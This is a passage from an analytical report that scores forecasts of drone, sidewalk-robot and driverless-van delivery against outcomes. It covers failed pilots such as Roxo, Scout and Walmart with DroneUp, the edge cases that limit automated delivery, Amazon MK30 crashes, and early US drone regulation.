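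The target is easy to misread because it counts towns rather than sites. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon Prime Air targets 500 US towns by end of 2026* that one site in a dense suburb can cover dozens of municipalities, and that Amazon didn't say how many sites it would open. The 11 existing sites together cover about 1,925 square miles, the area of a circle 50 miles across. If new sites covered as many towns as the existing ones, Amazon would need to open about 55 more sites in four and a half months. It named only five metropolitan areas where it would open soon.

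The volume at each site is more impressive. If "thousands" a day means 3,000, the average site makes about 270 deliveries daily, and Meituan's busiest site makes just over 400. Walmart's 2022 capacity claim required about 81 a day from each site, which looked fanciful at the time. PwC credits Walmart with only 6,000 drone deliveries in a year. It dates them to 2021, although the 36-store network it lists beside them probably didn't exist until later. Walmart's assumption about what a site could handle has turned out to be modest, but its customers weren't ordering that much yet.

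Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, treats the August expansion as the fulfilment of what Bezos told *60 Minutes*. That dating is harsh, because Bezos forecast the start of a service, which came in December 2022, four to five years after his estimate. He was further off on the details. He promised delivery within half an hour, but Greenawalt writes that most orders arrive about 60 minutes after checkout. Bezos also said that 86 percent of the items Amazon delivered were light enough. Amazon now says that drones can carry more than 60 percent of the items customers buy most often, a different measure that also takes size into account.

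### Sidewalk robots and driverless vans

Sidewalk robots reached large numbers of deliveries before drones did. Starship made its 100,000th delivery in August 2019, two years before Wing, and reported a total of about nine million by autumn 2025. If Serve Robotics' 2,000 robots each made ten deliveries a day, a generous assumption, they would add about seven million a year. Sidewalk robots may therefore make more deliveries than drones, although most are meals carried a mile or two.

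Starship's early delivery total also casts doubt on whether it had more than 1,000 robots by the end of 2018, as it had planned. The company took until August 2019 to reach 100,000 deliveries, which 1,000 robots could make in 100 days at one delivery each per day. Starship therefore either had far fewer robots or left most of them idle.

Driverless vans have grown much faster than either, and almost all of that growth has been in China. Neolix, a Chinese manufacturer, says that more than 30,000 of its vans operate in over 320 cities (Browning, 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). Those cities are in more than 20 countries and regions, but some of the foreign projects are still trials. Neolix has large domestic rivals such as Zelos, so the Chinese total is probably higher than Neolix's figure.

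Neolix counts vans and kilometres, not parcels, but one local example suggests how much a van can deliver. 刘 and 盛 (2026) report in *长沙邮政无人配送车日投递量超5000件* that the postal service in the city of Changsha runs 40 driverless vans, which together deliver more than 5,000 items a day. That is about 125 per van, roughly half the load of the average Amazon van with a driver.

If all 30,000 Neolix vans carried as much, they would move about 3.75 million parcels a day, which might be as many as all the world's drones carry in a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the vans supply shops and factories. The fleet has also driven only 260 million kilometres in total, less than 9,000 per van, so many vans must be new or make short trips.

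Calling this last-mile delivery is somewhat misleading. *上半年邮政快递业稳中有进 彰显发展韧性和活力* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a depot in Yangzhou whose 12 driverless vans take parcels to pick-up stations and collect new ones on the way back. Customers then walk to the station. The van replaces the driver between the depot and the station, but people still load it, unload it and hand over the parcels. This is a simpler job than Joerss and colleagues imagined for their lockers on wheels.

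### Machines' share of all parcels

Joerss and colleagues predicted parcel volumes well. They expected about 25 billion parcels in the United States and 5 billion in Germany in 2025. Industry counts for 2024 were roughly 22 billion and a little over 4 billion, so the forecasts were perhaps 10 to 20 percent too high.

The forecasts overestimated the share of parcels that machines would deliver. Drones made perhaps 2.5 million deliveries in the United States in 2026, or about one for every 9,000 parcels (0.011 percent). Adding seven million deliveries by sidewalk robots raises the share to about 0.04 percent. Both percentages are too high, because they count meals and groceries as automated deliveries but leave ordinary restaurant deliveries out of the total. McKinsey had forecast 80 percent by September 2026, which was too high by a factor of at least 2,000 in the US.

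The forecast for German drones was no more accurate. It implied about 500 million deliveries in 2025, but all of Europe had only about 45,000 drone deliveries in the first half of 2023, 9 percent of the world total. Even if every drone delivery in the world in 2025 had gone to a German address, the forecast would still have been more than 250 times the actual number.

Machines deliver a much larger share of parcels in China. Chinese carriers handled 100.38 billion express parcels in the first half of 2026, according to 王, or about 555 million a day. At that rate, they handle as many parcels in three minutes as Meituan's drones have delivered in total. If Neolix's vans carry 3.75 million parcels a day, they account for about 0.7 percent. If each van carried 500, the daily capacity Alibaba once gave for its smaller robots, their share would be 2.7 percent.

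This is the reverse of the geography that McKinsey expected, with high-wage countries in the lead.

### The scores

The table includes only forecasts whose results are clear enough to score. It leaves out JD.com's drone sites, which were largely for freight before the last mile, and Starship's campus plan, which was about places served. Nobody publishes a reliable count of delivery drones in use, so the fleet estimates in the Gartner rows assume that each drone makes three deliveries a day, which is low for a working drone. If the average is higher, the fleet is smaller and the forecasts were even further off.

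| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos: Amazon drone service begins | End of 2017 to end of 2018 | December 2022 | 4 to 5 years | – |
| Vos: Google drone business running | End of 2017 | Wing's deliveries date from about 2018 | About 1 year | – |
| Joerss and colleagues: machines deliver 80% of parcels in developed countries | September 2026 | 0.01 to 0.04% in the US | Not reached | 2,000 to 7,000 |
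| Joerss and colleagues: 500 million drone deliveries in Germany | 2025 | At most 2 million worldwide | Not reached | Over 250 |
| Starship: more than 1,000 robots | End of 2018 | Probably far fewer in August 2019 | At least 8 months | – |
| Amazon: deliveries "within months" | June 2020 | December 2022 | 2.5 years | – |
| Gartner: 122,000 retail drones shipped in the year | 2023 | Enough deliveries for about 900 drones | Not reached | Probably over 100 |
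| Gartner: a million retail drones in use ("could") | End of 2026 | Enough deliveries for 2,000 to 4,000 drones | Not reached | Probably over 200 |
| Alibaba: 10,000 delivery robots, read as a forecast for China | September 2024 | Over 30,000 Neolix vans by October 2026 | At most 2 years | About 0.3 by 2026 |
| McKinsey: nearly 1.5 million drone deliveries worldwide | 2022 | Almost 875,000 | At least 2 years | 1.7 |
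| Walmart: capacity for a million drone packages a year, read as a volume | End of 2022 | About 6,000 in an early year | Unclear | About 170 |
| Carbon: Amazon drones in Britain | End of 2024 | February 2026 | Just over 1 year | – |
| Carbon: Amazon drones in Italy | End of 2024 | Not open by August 2026 | At least 20 months | – |
| PwC: 5 million drone deliveries worldwide | 2024 | 1 to 2 million | At least 2 years | 2.5 to 5 |
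| PwC: 8 million | 2025 | 1 to 2 million | At least 1 year | 4 to 8 |
| PwC: 13 million | 2026 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | Not reached | 3 to 5 |

Most forecasts of when a service would begin were one to five years too early. Volume forecasts varied widely in accuracy, and how far ahead they looked explains much of the difference. McKinsey's one-year forecast was off by a factor of 1.7, PwC's forecasts for up to two years ahead were off by single-digit factors, and the predictions made six to ten years ahead were off by factors in the hundreds or thousands.

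Alibaba's row needs a more charitable reading than the others. The company set a target for its own fleet, and Browning reports that in January 2026 its logistics arm agreed to invest in Zelos and combine its autonomous driving unit with it. Other firms built most of the machines, and most are vans that use the road. Still, anyone who used Alibaba's target to predict the number of self-driving delivery vehicles in Chinese cities would have guessed too low.

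Amazon's target of 500 million drone packages a year is not due until the end of the decade. If the company delivers between 500,000 and 1.2 million in 2026, it will need roughly fivefold growth every year for four years to reach that target. At 270 deliveries a day from each site, it would need about 5,000 sites.

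## What did demonstrations and pilot programmes leave out?

Bezos gave his estimate of four to five years just after showing a film of a drone delivering a package. Such a demonstration shows that a machine can do the job at least once, in conditions the company chose. It leaves out how often the machine fails, what each delivery costs and what share of addresses it can reach, and the size of any future service depends on all three.

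### How little one success proves

Suppose a machine fails on a fraction *p* of its deliveries, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A company can film a successful delivery even if its drone fails nine times in ten. Longer runs are better evidence. As a rule of thumb, after *n* deliveries without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

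Wing (2019) announced that it had made more than 3,000 trial deliveries to Australian homes in the 18 months before it opened its Canberra service. Even if every one had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,000. By 2023, Wing was making about 1,000 deliveries a day in Australia (Nelson, 2026, *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*), so that rate would have meant about one failure a day. This estimate also assumes that later deliveries resemble the trial ones, so successes on calm days are weak evidence of how reliable the service would be in wind.

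### Amazon's film and its first British delivery

As the 2013 film played, Bezos told Rose that this was "still…years away", according to the transcript in Gizmodo's *Amazon Promised Drone Delivery in Five Years… Five Years Ago*. But the film did not show how far the drone was from the service he described. Soper and Day report that the drones could barely fly a mile and that gusts tossed them around. Serving a customer ten miles away requires a 20-mile round trip. If a mile was the limit for the whole trip, the 2013 drone could have reached customers only within half a mile, which is one four-hundredth of the area Bezos had in mind.

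Amazon's engineers went through more than two dozen concepts rather than refine that machine. They settled on a drone that weighed 85 pounds so that it could carry a five-pound parcel far enough.

The delivery near Cambridge on 7 December 2016 was much better evidence. A customer ordered a television streaming device and a bag of popcorn, and the drone flew without human control from take-off to landing. GeekWire reports that the order arrived in 13 minutes. Conditions were still very favourable, since Amazon flew only in low winds and good visibility, according to Good Morning America.

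| Condition | 2013 film | December 2016 delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | None, as there was no service | Two in the trial, with free delivery |
| Landing site | Amazon's choice | A marked pad in the customer's field |
| Distance | Not stated | From a depot "just over the horizon" |
| Weather | Not stated | Daylight, low wind, good visibility |
| Staff present | Not stated | Not stated |

The 13 minutes is a best case. The trial had only two customers, so neither had to wait for a drone to return from another delivery. Most of Amazon's US drone orders now take about 60 minutes. The depot was also unusual because Amazon had built it specifically for drones, according to TechRadar's *The first Amazon Prime Air drone delivery has been completed*. With two households to serve, its cost per delivery must have been very high. A company can reasonably ignore that in a first trial, but it means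 the trial isn't good evidence of what drone delivery costs.

Amazon planned to open the trial "in the coming months" to dozens of customers who lived within several miles, and then to hundreds more. The trial never became a public service. David Carbon, who took over the drone business in 2020, closed its facilities in England.

### Five programmes from announcement to outcome

A pilot runs for longer than a demonstration, so it should be a better guide. One way to check is to follow the five well-publicised programmes below to their ends. Four began in 2019 and the other in 2021, so all have had at least five years to become lasting services.

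| Programme | Start | Stated ambition | Outcome | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx Roxo, a sidewalk robot | February 2019 | To "change the face of local delivery" | Ended October 2022 | Too little value in the near term |
| Amazon Scout, a sidewalk robot | Early 2019 | A new delivery system, with no numbers | Field tests ended October 2022 | Parts of it did not meet customers' needs |
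| Wing in Australia | April 2019 | Gradual expansion from three Canberra suburbs | Left Canberra in 2023 and Australia in January 2026 | No suitable site in Canberra; later, more demand in the US |
| Starship on US campuses | 2019 | 100 campuses by August 2021 | Peak of 67; withdrawal announced in June 2026 | More value in grocery delivery |
| Walmart with DroneUp | 2021 | 34 sites within reach of 4 million households | 18 hubs closed in August 2024; contract over by January 2025 | DroneUp called the closed sites too small to be sustainable |

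None of the five programmes still runs under its original operator. Five cases are too few to estimate a general survival rate, and their outcomes vary too much to call them all failures.

Roxo and Scout never got beyond testing. FedEx's *Delivering the Future* (2019) names six large retailers and restaurant chains, including Target and Walmart, as partners, but they had agreed only to help FedEx assess what retailers needed. In the first test, Roxo was to carry items between FedEx's own shops. At the launch, FedEx declined to discuss the robot's price, the cost of a delivery or the likely volume, according to TribLive. Three and a half years later, a FedEx executive told staff that Roxo "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements", according to an internal memo cited in *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service* (Contreras, 2022).

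Amazon stopped testing Scout in the same week. The test had begun with six robots in one neighbourhood near Seattle and spread to California, Tennessee and Georgia, according to Supermarket News' *Amazon shelves pilot of robotic delivery vehicle* (2022). About 400 people worked on Scout. An Amazon spokeswoman told Gizmodo that "there were aspects of the program that weren't meeting customers' needs", without saying which ones.

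Walmart's programme with DroneUp is a more instructive failure because it met its target for sites. At the end of 2022, Walmart announced that it and its contractors had 36 hubs in seven states and had made more than 6,000 deliveries in the past year, so PwC was wrong to date those deliveries to 2021. By late August 2023 the total since 2021 was just over 10,000, according to Walmart (2023). The 36 hubs had therefore added about 4,000 deliveries in nearly eight months, or roughly one per hub every two days.

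The promise to reach four million households from 34 sites was also doubtful. It required an average of about 118,000 households per site, but in Utah the drones served only customers within a mile of a store, according to Axios' *Walmart halts delivery drones in Utah* (2024). If the other sites had the same limit, they would have needed an average of about 37,000 households per square mile, roughly the density of Manhattan.

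In August 2024 DroneUp closed its hubs in Phoenix, Salt Lake City and Tampa. Walmart, which had announced a drone network for millions of homes two years earlier, then described its whole drone programme as "still a pilot" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024). Daleo reports in *Walmart, DroneUp End Delivery Partnership* that by January 2025 Walmart had ended the contract and given up its stake in DroneUp.

Wing left Australia despite having plenty of customers there. It once made more deliveries in Australia than in any other country, and it called its operations in Canberra and Logan "permanent" in *Submission 71*, its response to Australian planning guidelines. It stopped serving Canberra in 2023, after deciding to fly from shopping centres, which is much cheaper than flying from its own warehouses. Its head of public policy said that Canberra had no suitable site, according to Gizmodo Australia. Wing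 opened in Melbourne in 2024 but left the country less than two years later to concentrate on the United States.

When Wing's Canberra service opened, IEEE Spectrum doubted that delivering coffee, food and pharmacy items would be "sustainable long term". The Canberra service did close, but the doubt looks wrong about the business as a whole, since Wing says it left Australia to meet growing demand in the US.

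Starship's withdrawal is even stranger because campuses had supplied at least two-thirds of all its deliveries. Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating* gives a figure of almost seven million campus orders since 2019. Only months before announcing its departure, Starship was planning to expand to more campuses in 2026.

Starship Technologies (2026) is moving more than 1,200 robots from campuses to grocery delivery, where it says each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than with a courier. Its head of revenue told Axios (*A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*, 2026) that each robot made 12 or 13 deliveries a day on campus but had work for only six or seven months of the year, because students go home. A robot that makes 15 deliveries a day all year completes about twice as many a year.

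The students mostly kept their robot delivery service. Woolsey (2026) reports in *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus* that Avride, another robot maker, is taking over 21 of Starship's campuses, including George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship's campus service began. A forecast that robots would still be delivering on American campuses in 2026 would have been right, but it would soon have been wrong if it had named Starship as the operator.

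### How a pilot can mislead

Companies sensibly start where the work is easiest, but this makes their results hard to apply elsewhere. Few places have all the advantages that led DroneUp to concentrate on Dallas. Its chief technology officer told Magill, of the trade site DroneLife, that these included many customers close together, good weather and terrain, and a supportive state government.

Zipline estimates that Americans would want 55 billion deliveries a year, ten times the current number of instant deliveries, if people everywhere ordered as they do in Dallas, according to Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*. The estimate may be a fair measure of how much people in Dallas like the service, but it is much weaker evidence of demand in Seattle in November or among people who live in flats.

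Campuses have some advantages as sites for delivery robots. Starship called them "closed, controlled environments", and students live close together and want food at odd hours. But the long holidays made each robot less productive than it could be in a city. A pilot can therefore make a business look worse than it is, although companies have more reason to choose sites that make it look good.

Low prices can hide weak demand. Amazon charged its two Cambridge customers nothing. Scout's customers in California didn't choose robot delivery. Amazon explained at the time that they ordered as usual, with the same free shipping for Prime members, and either a van or a Scout brought the parcel. The test could show whether people minded robot delivery, but not whether they would pay for it. Walmart's customers did pay, but their $3.99 covered only about an eighth of DroneUp's cost.

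Extra staff can hide a machine's weaknesses during a pilot. Each Scout in California initially had a human "ambassador" walking with it, and it worked only in daylight on weekdays. A robot with an attendant saves no labour, and its deliveries are weak evidence of how it would perform alone. When DroneUp closed hubs in three cities, it cut 70 jobs, or about four per hub. If those hubs were no busier than the average Walmart site in 2023, each had several employees for every delivery it made in a day.

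News coverage adds another bias, because launches attract much more attention than closures. Roxo made its debut on *The Tonight Show*, a popular American television programme, but its end was announced in an internal memo. Wing announced its Canberra opening on its website. It left Australia in January 2026, and Nelson's article appeared more than four months later, in late May. Anyone counting launch announcements that spring would have included a service that no longer existed.

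Even accurate coverage can emphasise the wrong number. FreightWaves' *Breaking down Walmart's 2022 in drone delivery* reported 6,000 deliveries, then wrote "More importantly" and praised Walmart for opening all 36 hubs it had promised. The number of deliveries was a better guide to what happened next than the number of hubs.

### Which early figures were useful?

Some pilots grew, and a careful reader could have identified a few of them from published figures. The most useful figure was deliveries per day, especially per site. In 2023 Walmart's 36 stores together made about 17 drone deliveries a day, while Wing made about 1,000 a day in Australia. That August, Walmart hired Wing to fly from two stores near Dallas, within reach of 60,000 homes.

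The next useful sign was the growth in total deliveries. Walmart (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had made 150,000 drone deliveries, which had taken about four years. Fortune (2025) reported that the total had passed 300,000 by the start of October. It reached a million in May 2026 and was close to two million in August. Walmart's average rate rose from under 40,000 a month in the summer of 2025 to more than 250,000 a month a year later. Much of the increase probably came from new sites, so the growth at each store was slower. Still, anyone who judged Walmart's drones by the DroneUp years would have missed a change that was visible by October 2025.

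For ground robots, deliveries per robot are more informative than fleet size. Ohio State University has 125 Avride robots and typically sees about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 per robot. This is very close to Starship's figure for its own campus robots, which suggests that a busy campus can support about 12 daily deliveries per robot, whichever company makes it. Campus robots also have a short working year, which forecasters could have allowed for in 2019 by checking an academic calendar.

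Repeat orders also matter, because novelty can lead a customer to order once but rarely a hundred times. In its 2019 expansion announcement, Starship Technologies quoted a student who had used the robots more than 100 times in a few months. One enthusiast chosen by the company is weak evidence, and the share of customers who ordered again would have been much better.

The supervision ratio, the number of machines one person oversees at a time, indicates whether a service can grow without hiring in proportion. Wing had permission for one person to oversee up to 50 drones in Australia, more than three times its earlier limit (Wing, 2024). That was a legal maximum, and the usual number may have been far lower. Even so, Wing had much more room to spread its labour costs than DroneUp, which had planned a team of certified drone pilots at every participating store.

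These figures were a better guide to which operators would grow than to which places would keep their service. A customer in Logan could not have predicted from Wing's volume of 1,000 deliveries a day that the drones would be gone within three years.

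## Which unusual situations kept machines from working everywhere?

Wing's thousand deliveries a day showed that its drones could handle the yards and weather of a few Australian suburbs. A forecast that machines will deliver most parcels assumes that they can handle nearly every address on nearly every day of the year. The obstacle is the many edge cases, unusual situations that a machine must handle but was not mainly designed for. Each one is rare at any given house, but they are common overall because a delivery has several steps, each with its own edge cases.

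### Where a delivery can go wrong

| Step | Delivery drone | Sidewalk robot | Driverless van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the depot | High wind, heavy rain, dust on the sensors | Order not ready, crowded shop entrance | Parcel in the wrong compartment |
| Travelling | Cranes, other aircraft | High kerbs, snow, roadworks, busy crossings | Roadworks, double-parked cars, police directing traffic |
| Finding the address | Map pin on the neighbour's roof | Entrance at the back of the building | Gated estate, unmapped private road |
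| Choosing a drop point | Flat without a yard, trees, cables, pools | Pavement too narrow to wait on | No legal place to stop |
| Handing over | Child or dog below | Customer can't come down, or misses the message | The same, or a parcel too heavy to carry upstairs |
| Returning | Cables above the yard, headwind on a low battery | Theft, vandalism, flat battery | Uncollected parcels still on board |

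A human driver gets through most of this list without anyone noticing.

Ground machines have a great advantage over drones because they can stop. A sidewalk robot that meets a snowbank can stand still until a remote worker steers it around, though the food may arrive cold. A drone drains its battery while it hovers. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes Amazon's solution, a "safe contingent landing", in which the MK30 switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there, and a team goes out to fetch it. This helps in unforeseen situations if there is a clear spot nearby, but the drone is out of action until the team arrives. Vans fall between the two because they can stop, but a van that stops in a narrow street blocks everyone behind it.

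Swimming pools make it harder for delivery drones to choose a drop point because, from above, a pool is flat, open and free of obstacles, much like a good drop point. Soper and Day report that Amazon's drones needed software that could tell swimming pools from driveways. *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, 2026) describes a drone that dropped its package in the middle of the water.

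Delivery robots, automated vans and drones can't carry a package upstairs to a customer's door. A customer on the fourth floor has to come down to meet a robot or a van, and a drone that needs a yard can't serve that customer at all.

### What 99 percent per step adds up to

The formula for a run of successful deliveries also works for the steps within a single delivery. If ten steps must all succeed, and each does so 99 percent of the time, the chance that the order arrives is

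0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

About one order in ten fails, although each step would look excellent if engineers tested it alone. When failures are rare, a delivery's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate of each step. For only 1 in 1,000 deliveries to fail, each of the ten steps can fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

Remote staff can greatly increase the share of deliveries that arrive. If they rescue nine out of ten failures at every step, the success rate of each step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent and about 99 percent of deliveries arrive, but the company has to pay the staff.

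| Failure rate per delivery | At 1,000 deliveries a day | At 1 million deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 a day | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 27 years | 1 every 10 days |

How many failures a company can tolerate depends on what happens when a delivery fails. Most failures only cause a late or missing order. If each takes half an hour of staff time to fix, a failure rate of one in ten adds an average of three minutes of work per delivery. New York's app couriers need about 24 minutes per order, including waiting, so a robot could fail that often and still save labour. A van driver spends about two and a half minutes on each parcel, so the same failure rate would cancel the whole saving. This holds whether a company makes 1,000 deliveries a day or a million.

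Residents and reporters react to the number of crashes and rarely consider the crash rate, so a delivery service needs a lower rate as it grows. If a company can survive one crash a month, it can crash once in 30,000 deliveries when it makes 1,000 a day, but only once in 30 million when it makes a million a day. A drone that is reliable enough for one town may therefore crash a thousand times too often for a national service.

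The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption for a fleet in which every drone runs the same software and many fly the same route. Amazon, for example, twice lost two drones to the same problem within ten minutes.

### Amazon's crashes

Five Amazon drones crashed in four months of 2021 at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, according to Soper and Day. In May a propeller came off. In June a motor failed as a drone switched from climbing to forward flight. The automatic landing function and a function meant to stabilise the aircraft then failed too. The drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned 25 acres.

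The pauses in testing were short. After one motor failure, some of the team wanted to resume within five days and said they had checked roughly 180 motors on about 30 other drones. Cheddi Skeete, a project manager whom Amazon later dismissed, doubted that anyone could have checked so many so quickly. Amazon disputed the number that needed checking. *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (Banse and Sierra, 2022) reports that the drones had crashed several times at Pendleton by June 2022. Amazon still went ahead with its plans for customers in California.

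Test crashes are weak evidence about a finished service, since engineers deliberately push prototypes until they break. The June crash is still worrying because the backups failed along with the motor.

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was coming in to land at Pendleton when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second drone at 183 feet. Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) explains that the lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses, had given false readings, so the software registered that the drones had landed while they were still in the air.

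Accounts differ on whether rain played a role. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, wrote that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. FLYING writes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The update is not in doubt, and RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

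Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in on landing. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. If each sensor were wrong once in 1,000 landings (an invented rate), independently of the others, the chance of at least two being wrong on the same landing would be about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 1 in 330,000. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

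The company suspended customer deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. It said the crashes were not the main reason, and that dust in Arizona could also disturb the altitude readings. The company fixed the problem by combining several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes in March.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in calm air and daylight, with ten miles of visibility. *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a page on NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the agency's records, gives the timeline. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, and they found no obstacles at 6:58 that morning. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a building crew put up the crane, which reached about 197 feet, close to the drones' planned altitude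 of about 200 feet. The first drone hit the boom at 9:49, and the second hit it nine minutes later, while the crane operator was still looking into the first impact.

*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries on Thursday, the day after the collisions, and planned to resume on Friday. Amazon's internal review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. The finding of no fault is strange, because both drones flew into a stationary crane. It makes sense only if the design relied on the morning scan to keep the route clear. More frequent scans shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but they would be unnecessary if the drones could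 reliably detect cranes.

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. It made a safe contingent landing, and Amazon reported the incident to the FAA and paid for the cable. Jackson and Cooper (2026) report in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* that on 20 November 2026 another drone hit a cable after a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. That drone lost a propeller. It landed on a neighbour's roof and tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut the power to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*.

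Both drones had come down into the yard without touching the cable, and both customers had their packages, so a count of successful deliveries would include these two flights. The repetition suggests that the drones still could not reliably avoid thin cables after another year of work, although the FAA was still investigating the Michigan crash in late November.

On 4 February 2026, between the two cable strikes, a drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. Daleo, in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*, notes that it was the second MK30 incident in the state in three months. Federal regulators were still investigating in November, so there is no official cause. Amazon has since agreed to change some of its operations in the city, and the city manager told Magill the changes would help its relations with nearby neighbourhoods.

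Amazon's drones hit buildings at least twice in 2026, when they probably made between 500,000 and 1.2 million deliveries, or roughly one such crash for every 250,000 to 600,000 deliveries. With only two events, the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower. An Amazon spokesperson said in November that the drones made nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). At that pace, the estimated rate means a crash every six to fourteen weeks. At Amazon's target of 500 million packages a year, it would mean two to five crashes a day.

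### Solved or avoided?

Engineers solved some of these problems. The drone that Bezos showed in 2013 struggled in modest gusts, while the MK30 cruises at about 70 miles an hour and is in regular service. The altitude fix also looks like a real solution, because the same drones can now fly over the same dusty ground with less risk.

Companies handled many other problems by avoiding them. Amazon restricts drone delivery in certain weather and to homes without outdoor space. Serve's customers come out to the kerb, so its robots never have to climb a step. Yangzhou's driverless vans stop at pick-up stations, so they don't have to find each front door.

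Amazon designed its MK27 delivery drone to land in customers' yards, with enclosed propellers in case a person or pet came too close. The MK30 stays in the air and drops the package from about 13 feet. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that this change may explain why the MK30 lacks the earlier model's landing prongs. If so, avoiding the risks of landing in yards led Amazon to remove a safeguard for landing at its own depot.

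Avoiding unusual situations is a sensible way to run a business, and the rapid growth of 2026 relied on it. It is much less help to a forecaster, because each situation avoided limits how many addresses the service can ever reach, while a solved problem stays solved when the service moves to a new city. McKinsey's forecast of 80 percent left very little room for avoidance.

### How many addresses are out of reach?

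Most American addresses can't get drone deliveries today simply because no operator flies near them. Amazon's 11 sites serve about 1,925 square miles. At 2,500 people per square mile, a plausible density for suburbs, about 4.8 million people would live within range, or 1.4 percent of the population. Walmart and Wing hope to reach 10 percent by 2027, so all the operators together probably cover less than a tenth of the population now.

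Greenawalt warns that not all locations in the postcodes Amazon's drones serve are eligible, but doesn't say how many are excluded. About a quarter of American homes are in buildings with more than one unit, and few of these have a private yard. If trees, cables or cramped plots rule out 10 to 20 percent of the remaining houses, which is a guess, drones could reach roughly 60 to 68 percent of addresses. Shared drop points, such as a marked square in a car park, would let drones serve many flats, but residents would have to walk to collect their packages.

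The problem in rural areas is too few customers. Homes there have plenty of space for a drone to deliver, which is partly why Joerss and colleagues expected drones to serve them. But an area of 175 square miles with 30 people per square mile has only about 5,000 residents. To match the 270 deliveries a day that Amazon's average site made in August, every resident would have to order about once every three weeks. Roughly a fifth of Americans live in rural areas. If drones never serve them, the share of addresses out of reach rises to a little over half.

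Which addresses a ground machine can serve depends on whether the parcel must reach the door or only the kerb. A driverless van could in principle stop outside almost any home on a public road, but it can't take a parcel up to the door of an upstairs flat. Sidewalk robots have the same limit, and they also need a usable pavement and a shop or restaurant within about two miles.

These limits matter less for today's volumes than one might expect. Under the generous assumptions that a tenth of Americans live within range of a drone, about two-thirds of their homes qualify, and 60 percent of what they order is small and light enough, drones could carry about 4 percent of the country's parcels. They actually make about one delivery for every 9,000 parcels, several hundred times less. Edge cases help explain why Amazon's service took until 2022 to open, and they would stop drones from ever carrying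 everything, but they can't explain why drones carry so little even where they already fly.

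## How much of the delay was due to regulation?

The drone industry has long blamed regulation for the delay, with some justification. Until April 2019, no company in the United States could legally charge for carrying other people's goods by drone beyond the operator's sight. But a ban also holds up services that would have failed anyway, so its length doesn't show how much delay it caused.

### The American rules, 2012 to 2026

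In 2012 Congress ordered the government to bring civil drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The relevant part of the law, U.S. Congress' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, also called for drones with a "sense and avoid capability", meaning they could keep clear of other aircraft without a pilot on board. Bezos presumably had this timetable in mind when he ruled out deliveries before 2015. The day after the broadcast, Dillow wrote that few people in aerospace expected the FAA to meet the deadline, so even in 2013 a forecaster could have known that the date was doubtful.

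The FAA missed its deadline for integrating drones. When the deadline passed, the industry association AUVSI and 28 other organisations complained that the agency had not even finished its rule for small drones, according to The American Surveyor's *AUVSI and 28 Organizations Mark Missed FAA Deadline for UAS Integration* (2015). An FAA spokesperson replied that integration would have to proceed "on an incremental basis", the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

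The small-drone rule, Part 107, came out in June 2016 and legalised routine commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) noted that the rule did not permit flights beyond the operator's line of sight (BVLOS) or over people, two kinds of flight the industry valued highly. Companies could apply for waivers. In an early count that the Flight Safety Foundation reported, the FAA had approved 300 of more than 1,000 applications for waivers of all kinds.

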